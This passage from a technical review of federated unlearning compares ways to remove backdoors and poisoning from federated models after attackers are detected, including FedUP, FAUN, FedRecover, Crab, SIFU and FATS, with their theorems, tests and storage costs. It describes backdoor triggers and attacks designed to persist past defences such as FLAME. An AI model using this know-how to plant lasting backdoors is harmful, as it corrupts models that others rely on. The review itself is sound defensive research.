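| 10 (4) | IID | 75%, 73% | 89% | 2% | 1% | 1 | 26 |
| 20 (9) | IID | 75%, 74% | 93% | 3% | 2% | 3 | 37 |
| 20 (6) | Non-IID | 73%, 73% | 73% | 3% | 2% | 2 | 56 |
| 20 (9) | Non-IID | 73%, 71% | 90% | 3% | 2% | 2 | 47 |

FedUP removed nearly all of the backdoor, even when almost half of the clients were malicious, and lowered accuracy by at most two points. Results for label flipping were similar. Across all the experiments, FedUP recovered the model in one to four rounds, whereas retraining took 19 to 75.

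A real server would probably do somewhat worse, because the reported results use the best pruning percentage for each case. Finding that percentage requires checking the model on the attackers' data, which the server doesn't have. However, *FedUP* reports that slightly higher or lower percentages make little difference.

It also proposes an upper limit on the number of recovery rounds, namely the number of retraining rounds multiplied by the fraction of weights pruned, rounded up. This rule of thumb fails in one of the reported cases. With 20 clients, six of them malicious, and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, retraining after label flipping took 75 rounds and FedUP pruned 3% of the weights. The limit is therefore 3 rounds, but recovery took 4.

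A more serious limitation is that the method depends on the last round. In the experiments, the server detected and removed the attackers in a round in which they were attacking. If they had stopped earlier, or if the server had not selected them for that round, their latest models would contain little or no information about where the backdoor was. This matters most when the clients are phones, because the server selects only a tiny fraction of them each round. The server could keep each client's most recent model instead, but models from different rounds would differ for reasons unrelated to the attack.

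### Negating weights

NoT, a 2025 method that *FedUP* describes and tests, needs even less information. In that test, the server flips the sign of every weight in the network's first layer, and the remaining clients then retrain the model. A feature detector that used to respond strongly to a white square now responds in the opposite way, so the later layers no longer receive the signal that triggered the backdoor.

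NoT doesn't look at what the attackers changed, so it also disrupts the signals for ordinary images. In the *FedUP* experiments, it removed the malicious influence but needed 5 to 15 rounds to recover with IID data, while FedUP needed 1 to 3. With non-IID data, NoT took 12 to 20 rounds, and in several cases accuracy was still two to four points below its starting value.

In a separate test without an attack, NoT's accuracy was 50% after 20 rounds, compared with 56% before. FedUP used its own implementation of NoT because the original code was not public, so a better-tuned version might recover faster. NoT's advantage is that the server needs only the current global model. It took 0.2 MB of storage in that test, compared with 2.7 MB for FedUP and 54 MB for FedEraser.

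### Exaggerating the attack before subtracting it

FAUN, the method in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, combines subtraction with a small clean dataset on the server. It assumes that attackers push the model in roughly the same direction throughout training, so a few recent updates are enough to show that direction. For each attacker $i$, the server averages the last $R_m$ updates, with a default of 10:

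$$\bar g^i = \frac{1}{R_m}\sum_{r=0}^{R_m-1} g_{R-r}^i$$

where $R$ is the last round of the original training. The server then looks for a small addition $\delta$ that would make this average as harmful as possible to the current model $\hat w_t$, judging by the loss on its clean data:

$$\delta_t^i = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; L\left(\hat w_t - \bar g^i - \delta;\; D_{\text{proxy}}\right)$$

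It searches for $\delta$ with 30 small gradient steps, each time keeping the length within $\epsilon$. The idea is that removing a worst-case version of the attack will also remove harmful effects that the average misses. The server averages $\bar g^i + \delta_t^i$ over the attackers to get $\bar g_t^*$, and subtracts this while the remaining clients train:

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \eta\,\mathcal{A}(\hat g_t^1, \hat g_t^2, \ldots) - \lambda_t\,\bar g_t^*$$

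Here $\mathcal{A}$ combines the remaining clients' updates. The strength $\lambda_t$ is 1 for the first $T_a$ rounds (10 by default) and 0 after that, leaving only ordinary training.

The printed equations can't both be right. The search finds the direction in which subtraction does the most damage, and the last equation subtracts that direction. The method makes sense if the stored updates are the changes that clients made to the model and the search adds them to $\hat w_t$ instead of subtracting them.

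With that correction, the subtraction is strong. In the main experiment, 6 of 20 clients were malicious, so FedAvg had given them a combined weight of 30%, whereas FAUN subtracts their average update at full weight. Ten rounds of subtraction therefore undo roughly as much as 33 rounds of attack, even without the exaggeration.

The one-parameter example shows that subtraction can overshoot. The attacker changes its copy of the model by $-4$ each round, and the poisoned model is close to 6. In the first recovery round, honest training adds 2 and subtracting the attacker's change adds 4, which takes the model to 12. The next round takes it to 15, and it then approaches 18. When subtraction stops, honest training brings the model back towards 10. FAUN limits the number of subtraction rounds to prevent this overshoot and relies on ordinary training to restore most of the accuracy.

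FAUN uses only the attackers' updates, but the server must keep the last ten updates from every client because any client could turn out to be an attacker. With 20 clients, that is 200 updates at any time, compared with 4,000 for the full history of a 200-round run.

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories. FAUN ran for 50 rounds and retraining for 200. After the untargeted attack by Fang and colleagues, accuracy was as follows:

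| Dataset | Poisoned | FAUN | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.4% | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| AG News | 56.8% | 89.4% | 90.3% |

In the backdoor tests, the trigger was a white square, a red cross or a rare word, depending on the dataset:

| Dataset | Attack success rate: poisoned | FAUN | Retraining | Accuracy with FAUN | Accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
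| MNIST | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| AG News | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 90.2% | 90.3% |

FAUN came close to matching retraining in every experiment, and on MNIST it came closer than FedRecover, FedEraser or Crab. The gap was largest after the untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, at 2.3 points. This fits the expectation that a badly damaged model contains less that is worth keeping.

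The subtraction's contribution is harder to determine. With two rounds of subtraction, the attack success rate fell below 10%, and with eight or more it fell below 1%. But there is no result for 50 rounds of honest training from the poisoned model without subtraction. There is also no accuracy figure for a model retrained from scratch for 50 rounds, which might have been nearly as accurate on a dataset as easy as MNIST.

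### Fine-tuning on clean data

A server with enough clean data may not need to find the attackers' influence. It can fine-tune the poisoned model (continue training it) on that data, without clients' help or stored history.

The FedRecover experiments on MNIST included a baseline that fine-tuned the poisoned model for 100 passes over the server's clean data. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover's test error rate and attack success rate, more than the average client had.

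Fine-tuning also gave much higher error rates when the 1,000 examples contained the ten digits in different proportions from the full training set. This is a serious problem in practice, since operators often choose federated learning because they can't collect representative data themselves. A bank that knows only its own customers, for example, would have trouble assembling a dataset that represents every other bank's customers.

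FAUN also uses the server's clean data, but only to choose which direction to subtract. The remaining clients do the training that restores accuracy, so the server's data probably matter less than they do in fine-tuning.

### Whether honest training would be enough

The remaining clients together have a large dataset with the right distribution, so the server could exclude the attackers and continue training without any special repair. FedUP, NoT and FAUN all include several rounds of this training. If the training alone removes the attack, the other steps in these methods only save time.

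Early research suggested that backdoors fade. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), an attacker could raise a backdoor's success rate to almost 100% with a single malicious update, after which the rate gradually fell. A backdoor that made the model misclassify green cars faded faster than one based on a striped wall, perhaps because the honest clients' data contained images more like the green cars. In word prediction, backdoors based on common phrases also tended to fade faster. But even a fairly weak backdoor still worked more than 20 rounds after the attack.

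*Neurotoxin* (2022) explains this with a simple model in which the backdoor depends on one weight. If honest clients also use that weight, each of their updates may overwrite the attacker's value. If the chance of that is 5% per round, half of such backdoors are gone after 14 rounds. If it is 0.1%, because honest clients hardly ever change the weight, losing half takes almost 700 rounds.

More recent attacks exploit this. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested several attacks on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. The attackers took part for 400 rounds, after which only honest clients continued. The success rates of Neurotoxin and BadNets, an older attack, gradually declined, but that of a new attack, EDBA, stayed high, even though the server was also using FLAME, a defence that clips updates and adds noise to erase backdoors.

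*STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of backdoors in surveillance models, found that backdoor success rates above 40% fell quickly once the attackers left, but lower rates persisted for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, the rate had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds. An operator who saw the early drop might wrongly expect the backdoor to disappear soon.

Romandini, Mora and colleagues reject waiting for the model to forget the attack as a general remedy, but say it can help in large deployments where clients' data differ and few clients take part in each round. *FedUP* also found that models forget attacks faster with non-IID data, probably because varied updates overwrite more of the weights.

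The best evidence that pruning helps beyond excluding the attackers comes from a test in *FedUP* in which the server excluded them but pruned nothing. Ten rounds of honest training weakened the backdoor without eliminating it, while the full method needed at most three. Pruning the same share of weights at random helped a little but left part of the backdoor in place. Pruning the weights that were largest in the malicious models removed it, but recovery then typically took 8 to 10 rounds, and accuracy sometimes didn't fully return. So the choice of weights matters, at least over a short period. The test doesn't show whether honest training alone would have caught up after 50 or 100 rounds.

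The FedTrident results support the same conclusion, because honest clients kept training after the exclusions whether or not the server subtracted anything. Subtraction helped less there, but the server had already rejected many of the malicious updates.

None of these experiments used a backdoor designed to last. FedUP's white square is much like the trigger in BadNets, whose backdoor declined without any repair in the 2025 test. FAUN's triggers are also simple. Removal may be far more valuable against EDBA, since waiting doesn't work, but it may also be harder. FedUP identifies weights that honest and malicious clients change in different directions, and an attack that avoids conflict with honest training might leave few such weights.

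## What the guarantees and tests of removal show

Retraining from scratch removes the flagged clients' influence by construction. Every other method needs evidence that it does the same. Researchers offer mathematical guarantees and tests on the recovered model, but they disagree about what either should establish. Some guarantees bound how far the recovered model's parameters can be from those of a retrained model, while others compare how likely recovery and retraining are to produce a given model. Some tests check for the effects of the attack, and others for traces of the attackers' data.

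### FedRecover's theorem

Cao and colleagues assume that each client's loss is strongly convex and smooth. Roughly, this means that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ and at most $L$ in every direction. They also assume that no estimated update differs from the real one by more than a length $M$. The server uses FedAvg with a learning rate of at most $1/L$, has found all the attackers and doesn't use abnormality fixing. The recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the retrained model $w_t$ then satisfy

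$$\|\hat w_t - w_t\| \le q^t\,\|\hat w_0 - w_0\| + \frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\,\eta M, \qquad q = \sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

The proof follows the distance $d_t$ between the two models from one round to the next. In an exact round, both models move down the same bowl-shaped loss, so the distance shrinks at least by the factor $q$. In an estimated round, the recovering model's step also contains an error of at most $\eta M$. The weaker of these two inequalities covers every round:

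$$d_{t+1} \le q\,d_t + \eta M$$

Applying it repeatedly gives the theorem. (One line of the printed proof squares the clients' weights when it shouldn't, but the standard inequality without the squares leads to the same result.)

As the number of rounds grows, $q^t$ goes to zero and the bound approaches

$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}} = \frac{M}{\mu}\left(1+\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\right)$$

For small learning rates, the lasting error could be as large as about $2M/\mu$, or $20M$ if $\mu = 0.1$. If the estimates were perfect, $M$ would be zero and the recovered model would converge to the retrained one.

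The theorem's bound is fairly tight in the one-parameter example. When the server used a fixed curvature of 0.8 instead of 1, the model settled at 11 instead of 10, a lasting error of 1. The largest estimation error in any round was about 1.08, for which the theorem gives a bound of 1.85 on the lasting error.

After a short run, the bound may also be well below its limit. With $\mu = 0.1$, the same starting model for both runs and the learning rate from the MNIST experiments (0.0003), the bound is about $0.6M$ after 2,000 rounds. It would take about 200,000 rounds to come within 5% of its limit, $20M$.

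An operator doesn't know $M$, the worst error for any client in any round. The theorem assumes that $M$ is finite but doesn't specify its size, so $0.6M$ could be negligible or could exceed the distance between a clean model and a poisoned one.

The correction period $T_c$ doesn't appear in the bound either. Because the proof treats exact rounds as if they were estimated ones, it gives the same result whether clients send real updates every second round or never. Keeping the two inequalities separate would multiply the lasting error, for small learning rates, by about

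$$\frac{T_c - 1}{T_c}$$

That is 0.9 for the default period of 10, a reduction of only a tenth. But in the MNIST experiment after the untargeted attack, leaving out periodic correction raised the test error rate from 7% to 37%. Most of the benefit must therefore come from better estimates, meaning a smaller $M$. A theorem that expressed $M$ in terms of $T_c$ would be much more useful to an operator choosing a correction period.

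Cao and colleagues derive a trade-off between accuracy and client workload, in which the difference between the recovered and retrained models falls exponentially as clients do more work. However, this result assumes $M = 0$ and varies the total number of rounds, so an operator can't use it to decide how often to correct imperfect estimates.

Neural networks don't meet the convexity assumption. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, but swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, gives different parameters with the same outputs and therefore the same loss. Training can also move two nearby networks further apart. If the distance between them grew by 0.1% a round instead of shrinking, an early error would be about seven times as large after 2,000 rounds.

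All of the FedRecover experiments used neural networks, so the theorem covers none of them. Many also used the median or trimmed mean, which the theorem does not cover either. The evidence for FedRecover is therefore experimental.

### Crab's theorem

Jiang and colleagues don't assume convexity. They require a smooth loss and gradients no longer than $G$, and compare Crab's model $\tilde w_r$ after $r$ recovery rounds with a model $w_\tau$ after $\tau$ rounds of ordinary training. Their bound is

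$$\|\tilde w_r - w_\tau\| \le \sqrt{\eta\left[\Delta\,(r+\tau) + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2G^2\left(r\sum_{s=0}^{r-1} \check\sigma_s^2 + \tau\right)\right]}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the starting model's loss and the lowest possible loss, and $\check\sigma_s$ measures how much calibration stretched or shortened the clients' updates in round $s$.

Jiang and colleagues call $w_\tau$ the model trained from scratch, but in their proof it starts from Crab's rollback model. The rollback model already contains some of the attackers' influence, which the comparison doesn't measure because both runs start from that model. Before the first recovery round, the recovered model and $w_\tau$ are identical and the bound is zero, even if both contain a working backdoor.

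The proof limits how far each model can travel from the shared starting point and adds the two distances:

$$\|\tilde w_r - w_\tau\| \le \|\tilde w_r - \tilde w_0\| + \|w_\tau - \tilde w_0\|$$

Crab's bound does not depend on Crab being designed to imitate retraining, so it would also hold for two runs that moved in opposite directions. It also grows with the number of rounds, whereas FedRecover's bound levels off. Quadrupling both $r$ and $\tau$ at least doubles Crab's bound, even if the two runs end at the same model.

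Jiang and colleagues write that restarting from a later model often enlarges the bound. This is true at a fixed recovery round because they then compare Crab with a longer run of ordinary training. But at the end of recovery, $\tau$ always equals the original number of rounds. A later restart leaves fewer recovery rounds and usually a lower starting loss, so the final bound gets smaller even though more of the attackers' influence remains.

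The last line of the printed proof contains two algebraic mistakes. It combines $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ into $\sqrt{a+b}$, which is too small (3 + 4 is 7, while the square root of 9 + 16 is 5), and it drops a factor of $\tau$. The preceding steps give

$$\sqrt{\eta\tau\left(\Delta + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2G^2\tau\right)} + \sqrt{\eta r\left(\Delta + \frac{L}{2}\eta^2G^2\sum_{s=0}^{r-1}\check\sigma_s^2\right)}$$

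The upper bound doesn't justify calling the recovery "certified" in any strong sense. Liu, Jiang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Crab, write in their survey that certified removal should let whoever requested the removal verify it. After an attack, the server is the one requesting it. The server can't use Crab's theorem to verify the removal, because the theorem depends on quantities the server doesn't know and doesn't address the rollback model.

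### SIFU and the price of noise

A guarantee can instead compare probabilities. In *SIFU*, the server adds random noise to a saved model, and the noisy model must be about as likely to have any given property as one trained without the removed client. Formally, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P(\text{recovered} \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{clean} \in S) + \delta$$

and the same inequality must hold with the two models exchanged. Here, "clean" means a model trained without the client, with the same noise added.

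Suppose $S$ is the set of all models with a working backdoor, and clean training produces such a model with probability 0.1%. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the recovered model has a backdoor with probability at most about 0.27%. Further training with the remaining clients can't weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use the removed client. The guarantee is more informative than a limit on parameter distance, which doesn't establish how far a model must be from a cleanly trained one to have a backdoor.

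To decide how much noise to add, *SIFU* estimates how far client $c$ could have moved the model. In every round $s$, the server calculates the aggregate with and without the client and records the length of the difference, $\Delta_c(s)$. After $n$ rounds, it has

$$\Psi(n,c) = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} B^{(n-s-1)K}\,\Delta_c(s)$$

where $K$ is the number of local training steps per round and $B$ describes how much one step can stretch the distance between two models. $B$ is below 1 for strongly convex losses, equal to 1 for other convex losses and above 1 for non-convex ones.

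In the one-parameter example, $B$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 1. The attacker changes the first step from 5 to 2, a difference of 3, and the second from 4 to 1.33, a difference of 2.67. This gives $0.5 \times 3 + 2.67 = 4.17$, which is the distance between the poisoned model at 3.33 and the honest one at 7.5. The calculation uses the updates the client sent, so it should work even if the client made them up.

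The server then needs noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\,\Psi(n,c)$$

in each parameter. With the same values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, that is about 4.8 times $\Psi$. In a model with a million parameters, the noise as a whole would be almost 5,000 times as long as the influence it has to hide.

SIFU limits the noise by rolling back to an earlier model. The server sets a maximum noise level, finds the latest saved model for which that much noise is enough, adds the noise, and continues training with the remaining clients. If the maximum is very low, the server has to return to the initial model, which amounts to retraining. In the one-parameter example, even the model after round one would need noise with a standard deviation of about 15, so the server would probably start again from 0.

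The experiments in *SIFU*, which used 100 clients with 100 examples each, show why rollback is necessary. A version that added noise to the final model did well on MNIST and CelebA, but on CIFAR-10 the noise was so large that later training couldn't restore the model.

These experiments set $B = 1$ for neural networks, although the theorem requires a value above 1. If $B$ were 1.01, a change made 1,000 local steps earlier would count about 21,000 times as much, and almost no model saved after a client had taken part would pass. SIFU may still remove clients well in practice, but the proof doesn't establish the stated guarantee for the networks in the experiments.

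SIFU's guarantee applies to each client separately, which is another problem when attackers work together. To remove several clients at once, SIFU uses the largest of their individual $\Psi$ values. Suppose that 6 of 20 equally weighted clients send the same malicious update. Leaving out one of them changes the average by 1/19 of the gap between that update and the average. Leaving out all six changes it by 6/14 of the gap, about eight times as much. The server could therefore choose a model that hides each attacker's influence but not the group's. To avoid this, it would have to measure the group's joint effect, but it doesn't know who belongs to the group until after detection.

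SIFU also lets clients calculate $\Delta_c$ themselves if they want to hide their updates from the server. This is sensible for honest clients, but an attacker could report a falsely small value.

### Other methods that add noise

FedRecovery, which is unrelated to FedRecover, is meant to provide the same kind of guarantee without further training. According to *FedRecovery* (2023), the server subtracts a weighted sum of the removed client's gradient residuals from the global model, then adds enough Gaussian noise to make the result statistically indistinguishable from a retrained model. The method doesn't assume convexity.

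Subtraction reduces the noise needed, because the noise only has to hide the error that subtraction leaves behind. In the one-parameter example, simple subtraction after two rounds leaves an error of 1.5, compared with 4.17 without subtraction. Under SIFU's formula, this would reduce the noise by almost two thirds. But the error from simple subtraction grows without limit in a longer run, so the noise FedRecovery needs depends largely on how well its weights correct for this growth. Any accuracy lost to the noise is also permanent, because there are no later training rounds.

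*Upcycling Noise for Federated Unlearning* (2024) proposes FUI, which adjusts the noise in the global model to control the degree of unlearning. It treats the choice of degree as a game in which the server and the departing client each pursue their own interests. This is reasonable when a client chooses to leave, but the server has no reason to negotiate with an attacker.

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can affect the probability distribution over trained models, usually by clipping updates and adding noise during the original training. Romandini, Mora and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove the contributions of malicious clients. It can limit the damage in advance, but the limit weakens quickly as the number of malicious clients grows. If one client can change a probability by a factor of at most $e$ (with $\delta = 0$), then 20 clients can change it by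 a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the limit gives no protection against them as a group.

### FATS and exact unlearning

FATS (2024) aims for a stronger result, in which the recovered model has exactly the same distribution as a retrained one. It relies on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to any event $A$:

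$$TV(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

A training algorithm is $\rho$-stable if changing one record moves the distribution of its final model by at most $\rho$. The server can then often keep its current model when a record is removed.

A biased coin shows how this works. Suppose training with a certain record gives heads 60% of the time, and training without it gives heads 50% of the time, so the distance is 0.1. If the original result was tails, the server keeps it. If it was heads, the server keeps it with probability 5/6 and otherwise changes it to tails. The final result is heads exactly half the time, as it would be without the record, but the server changes the result in only 10% of cases. With a real model, changing the result means recomputing part of the training.

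*Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) introduced this approach for data held in one place. Its exactness doesn't depend on convexity, so it can apply to neural networks. This is an advantage over FedRecover's theorem, whose guarantee requires convexity. The additional assumptions concern only how long the procedure takes.

FATS applies the method to federated learning with a modified FedAvg. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* notes that the operator has to follow its training schedule and maintain its assumptions from the beginning. An operator who trained with ordinary FedAvg can't use FATS after discovering an attack. Stability also limits how much the model may depend on any one record, which can conflict with learning as much as possible from the data.

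Stability is also much easier to maintain against one deletion than against a large attack. If one record can move the distribution by $\rho$, then $k$ records can move it by up to $k\rho$. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, 20 attackers together held about 12,000 records. A guarantee for one record would give no useful bound on the effect of removing all of them unless $\rho$ were below 1/12,000. Consistent with this, Quan and colleagues found that FATS nearly always required near-full retraining after 20% of the data was deleted.

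Attackers may also gain more influence than their records would normally give them, for example by multiplying an update by ten. The definition doesn't cover this because it assumes that clients follow the training algorithm. Detectors also tend to flag clients that have visibly affected the model, and the server is least likely to be able to keep the original result after removing those clients. An exact method could still retrain correctly in such cases, but it would save little.

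Exact-Fun uses rounding to make training more stable. If removing a record changes a parameter from 1.32 to 1.29 and the server rounds both to 1.3, the rest of the run can stay the same. In the one-parameter example, though, the attacker changes the first step by 3, and rounding coarse enough to remove that difference would probably ruin the model.

*Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to training that uses loss values instead of gradients. Its definition of stability covers the final model but not the algorithm's internal state. This matters if the server stores history, because the model can be clean while the attackers' updates are still on disk. The server must make sure that no later recovery uses them.

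### When an attack success rate means success

Most of the evidence comes from tests, because the theorems establish little about poisoned neural networks. When calculating the attack success rate, Cao and colleagues exclude inputs whose true label is already the attacker's target, whereas Jiang and colleagues include them.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the test inputs belongs to the target class. If the model recognises a fraction $a$ of those and wrongly gives the target label to a fraction $f$ of the others, the rate with all inputs included is

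$$p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

With $p = 0.1$ (roughly the share in Crab's tests), $a = 1$ and $f = 0.01$, this is 10.9%. Cao and colleagues would report 1% for the same model. FedRecover's 1% and Crab's 10% can therefore both mean that the backdoor no longer works. When Crab stored only 30% of the rounds, its rate was nearly 15%, or about 6% by Cao and colleagues' measure. That is higher than ideal but far below the rate for a fully working backdoor.

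Even a clean model won't score zero. If a model misclassifies 7% of images and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong digits, it gives each wrong label to about 0.8% of images. This is close to FedRecover's result of 1% with a test error rate of 7%. Running the same inputs without the trigger is a useful check, since a backdoor should make the target label much more common when the trigger is present.

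A broken model can also have a low attack success rate, as the replay experiments showed, so the test error rate must be low too. The attack success rate can be measured only for a known trigger. Researchers know the trigger because they planted it, but an operator usually has only a list of suspected clients. An attacker may also have planted several triggers, and testing one gives little evidence about the others.

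### When a membership inference rate means forgetting

The disagreement over membership inference is harder to resolve. Jiang and colleagues regard a rate of 37.97% on MNIST as evidence that Crab worked, because it is much lower than the rate before recovery. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, which introduced FAUN, treats 50% as ideal because random guessing would give that rate.

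The best result depends on what the percentage measures. If it is the share of correct answers on an equal mix of used and unused records, 50% is best. A rate of 38% would be worse, because anyone who reversed the answers would be right 62% of the time. But if it is the share of the removed clients' records that the test labels as training data, the best result is the rate for similar records that the model has never seen, which might be 38%, 10% or something else.

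Romandini, Mora and colleagues suggest a better standard in their survey. Both the attack success rate and the membership inference rate should match those of a retrained model, whatever those happen to be. In the FAUN experiments on MNIST after the untargeted attack, retraining scored 48.3%:

| Method | Accuracy | Membership inference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.8% | 48.3% |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 51.9% |
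| FedEraser | 95.3% | 69.3% |
| Crab | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 58.2% |

FedEraser was more accurate than Crab and FedRecover but had by far the worst membership score. That score is hard to explain, because the attackers' influence can survive FedEraser only in the lengths of the honest clients' stored updates. Those lengths seem unlikely to reveal which of roughly 18,000 images the attackers held.

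The test was more likely measuring something other than memory. Membership tests often treat a confident prediction as a sign that a record was in the training data, and FedEraser's long steps may have made the model overconfident in general, even about images it had never seen. Running the test on comparable unused images would check this.

Some other measures set unrealistic targets for forgetting. One metric in the survey counts forgetting as complete when the model's answers on the removed client's data match random guessing. But a model retrained without that client can still learn from other clients to classify those records correctly. In an experiment by Romandini, Mora and colleagues with CIFAR-100 data distributed similarly across clients, a model trained without a certain client still classified 76.8% of that client's training images correctly, compared with 87.0% when the client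 took part.

Comparing parameters with those of a retrained model has a similar problem. Two clean training runs with different random choices can produce quite different parameters, so a distance of zero isn't a realistic target for a neural network.

### Forgetting a client and undoing its harm

Membership inference tests whether particular records were used to train the model, which matters to a client that leaves for privacy reasons and wants its records forgotten. After an attack, the operator wants the model to stop making the mistakes that the attacker planned, and may not care whether the model retains traces of some harmless images from the attacker's dataset. Attack success measures how often those planned mistakes still occur.

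A model could lose every trace of the individual poisoned images and still have the backdoor, because it has learned a general rule about the trigger. That rule is why the backdoor works on the test images researchers use to measure it, which were never in the training data. Conversely, training on triggered images with the correct labels could remove a backdoor while the model still retained traces of the attacker's ordinary images.

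In an untargeted attack, the crafted updates may contain little information about the attackers' own data, so a good membership score could mean that the model never learned much about that data.

The two aims are easy to confuse because unlearning researchers often use backdoors to measure forgetting. Romandini, Mora and colleagues describe a technique in which data owners mark their records with a trigger and later check whether the model responds to it. The backdoor in that test only labels the data, whereas in recovery from an attack it is the damage that has to be removed.

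The choice of aim also affects what counts as good performance. *Federated Unlearning: a Perspective of Stability and Fairness* (2024) proves that unlearning unavoidably conflicts with keeping the global model's performance when the best model for all clients differs greatly from the best model for the remaining ones. This is a loss if the departing client was an honest hospital with unusual patients. If the client was an attacker, the operator has no reason to keep the model good at what the attacker wanted and can judge performance on the remaining clients alone.

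In practice, membership inference also requires the flagged clients' records, and an operator would have no reason to trust records that the attackers supplied.

### How to settle the dispute

The most useful next step for the theory would be to measure FedRecover's estimation error. In a simulation, researchers can request a real update from every client in every round and compare it with the estimate, without using it in the recovery. This would give $M$ directly and show how it changes with the correction period. Starting with a strongly convex model, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, would test whether the bound is close to the true value where it applies. Repeating the measurement on a neural network would show how quickly the bound fails. Crab needs a comparison with a model retrained from a fresh start, since its theorem doesn't cover that.

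To test removal, researchers should retrain several times with different random choices and report the spread. A recovered model is convincing if its test error rate, its attack success rate and its predictions on the flagged clients' data all fall within that spread. The attacks should include backdoors designed to survive honest training, and the people running the recovery shouldn't know the triggers.

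If tests found no working backdoor in 20 recovered models, the recovery method could still fail as often as 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 runs without a failure, which is practical on MNIST but would take a lot of compute for a model of the size that companies deploy.

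## What recovery costs, who pays, and how the methods compare

Recovery uses four main resources. Clients provide computation and communication, which use battery and mobile data on a phone. The server's operator provides computation and storage. Of the four, only storage has to be provided for recovery in every training run, whether or not an attack happens.

The methods divide these costs very differently. The table below compares them at their default settings on the same job, with 20 clients, six of them malicious, and 200 rounds of training.

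| Method | Client computation, in rounds | Communication, in rounds | Extra work for the server | Stored client updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 200 | 200 | None | 0 |
| FedEraser | About 50 | About 100 | Rescales updates | 2,000 |
| FedRecover | 42 or more | 42 or more | Estimates updates in up to 158 rounds | 4,000 |
| Crab | Up to 120 | Up to 120 | Compares models and updates, rescales updates | 1,680 |
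| FedUP | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | Ranks and prunes weights | 20 |
| FAUN | 50 | 50 | Runs 1,800 search steps on clean data | 200 |

FedEraser's clients take part in 100 rounds but do half the usual training in each. FedUP's range comes from its own experiments. Jiang and colleagues list retraining as needing as much storage as FedRecover, but retraining needs none because it doesn't use the history.

Cao and colleagues measure efficiency only by the number of rounds in which clients compute real updates. FedRecover does well on that measure, but its saving here is at most 79%, compared with almost 89% in a run of 2,000 rounds. The saving is smaller here because the warm-up and final tuning always take 25 rounds, which is a larger share of a short run.

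Some methods require no work from clients during recovery. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* describes one, F²L², that replaces a pretrained network with a linear approximation so that the server can remove a client with a single correction. This suits deployments where many clients are offline, but the operator has to choose the method before training starts.

### How much history the server keeps

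Suppose there are $n$ clients, $T$ rounds and $M$ parameters in the model. The stored client updates then contain the following number of values:

| Method | Stored values | Share of the full history by default |
|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | $nMT$ | 100% |
| FedEraser | $nM\lfloor T/\Delta t \rfloor$ | 50% |
| Crab | $\lambda\delta\, nMT$ | 42% |

FedEraser stores client updates from one round in every $\Delta t$, with $\Delta t = 2$ by default. Crab stores updates from a fraction $\lambda$ of the rounds and a fraction $\delta$ of the clients in each. With its defaults of $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.7$, it stores 42% of the client updates.

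Cao and colleagues estimate that FedRecover would need roughly 100 TB of storage for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds of training ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The network has about 270,000 parameters, so at four bytes each, one update takes 1.08 MB and 100 million updates take 108 TB. FedEraser would need 54 TB and Crab about 45 TB. For ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, FedRecover would need about 4,400 TB.

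In Cao and colleagues' experiments, FedRecover used at most 200 GB of storage. That figure may be rough, since the client updates on the Purchase dataset alone would take about 287 GB at four bytes per value. Cao and colleagues consider such storage requirements acceptable for a modern data centre, partly because the server can keep the history on hard disks instead of in main memory.

Storage is a much smaller problem for institutions. Twelve hospitals training ResNet-18 for 1,000 rounds would produce about 530 GB of updates, which fits on one disk. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) applies FedEraser's approach to search engines, where models can be very small. A million updates to a ranking model with 500 weights would take only 2 GB.

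With Crab, the server stores 42% of the full history after selecting which updates to keep, but it must hold every update from the current window until then. If the last window covers half of the training run, the server briefly holds 42% of the updates from the first half and all of those from the second, or 71% of the full history.

In the example with a million clients, FedRecover would also have to rely on old curvature measurements, a problem that more disks can't solve. Suppose 10,000 clients take part in each round, so that training lasts 10,000 rounds and each client takes part about once in every 100. With a correction every ten rounds, a given client would send a real update only about once in every 1,000 rounds. The measurements would often be hundreds of rounds old, compared with at most about 20 in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

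### Keeping less history

FedEraser and Crab could probably store far less than they do. Their calibration rule uses only the length of a stored update, which is a single number. The server could calculate the length when the update arrives and then delete the update. In the example with a million clients, storing only the lengths would take 400 MB instead of 108 TB.

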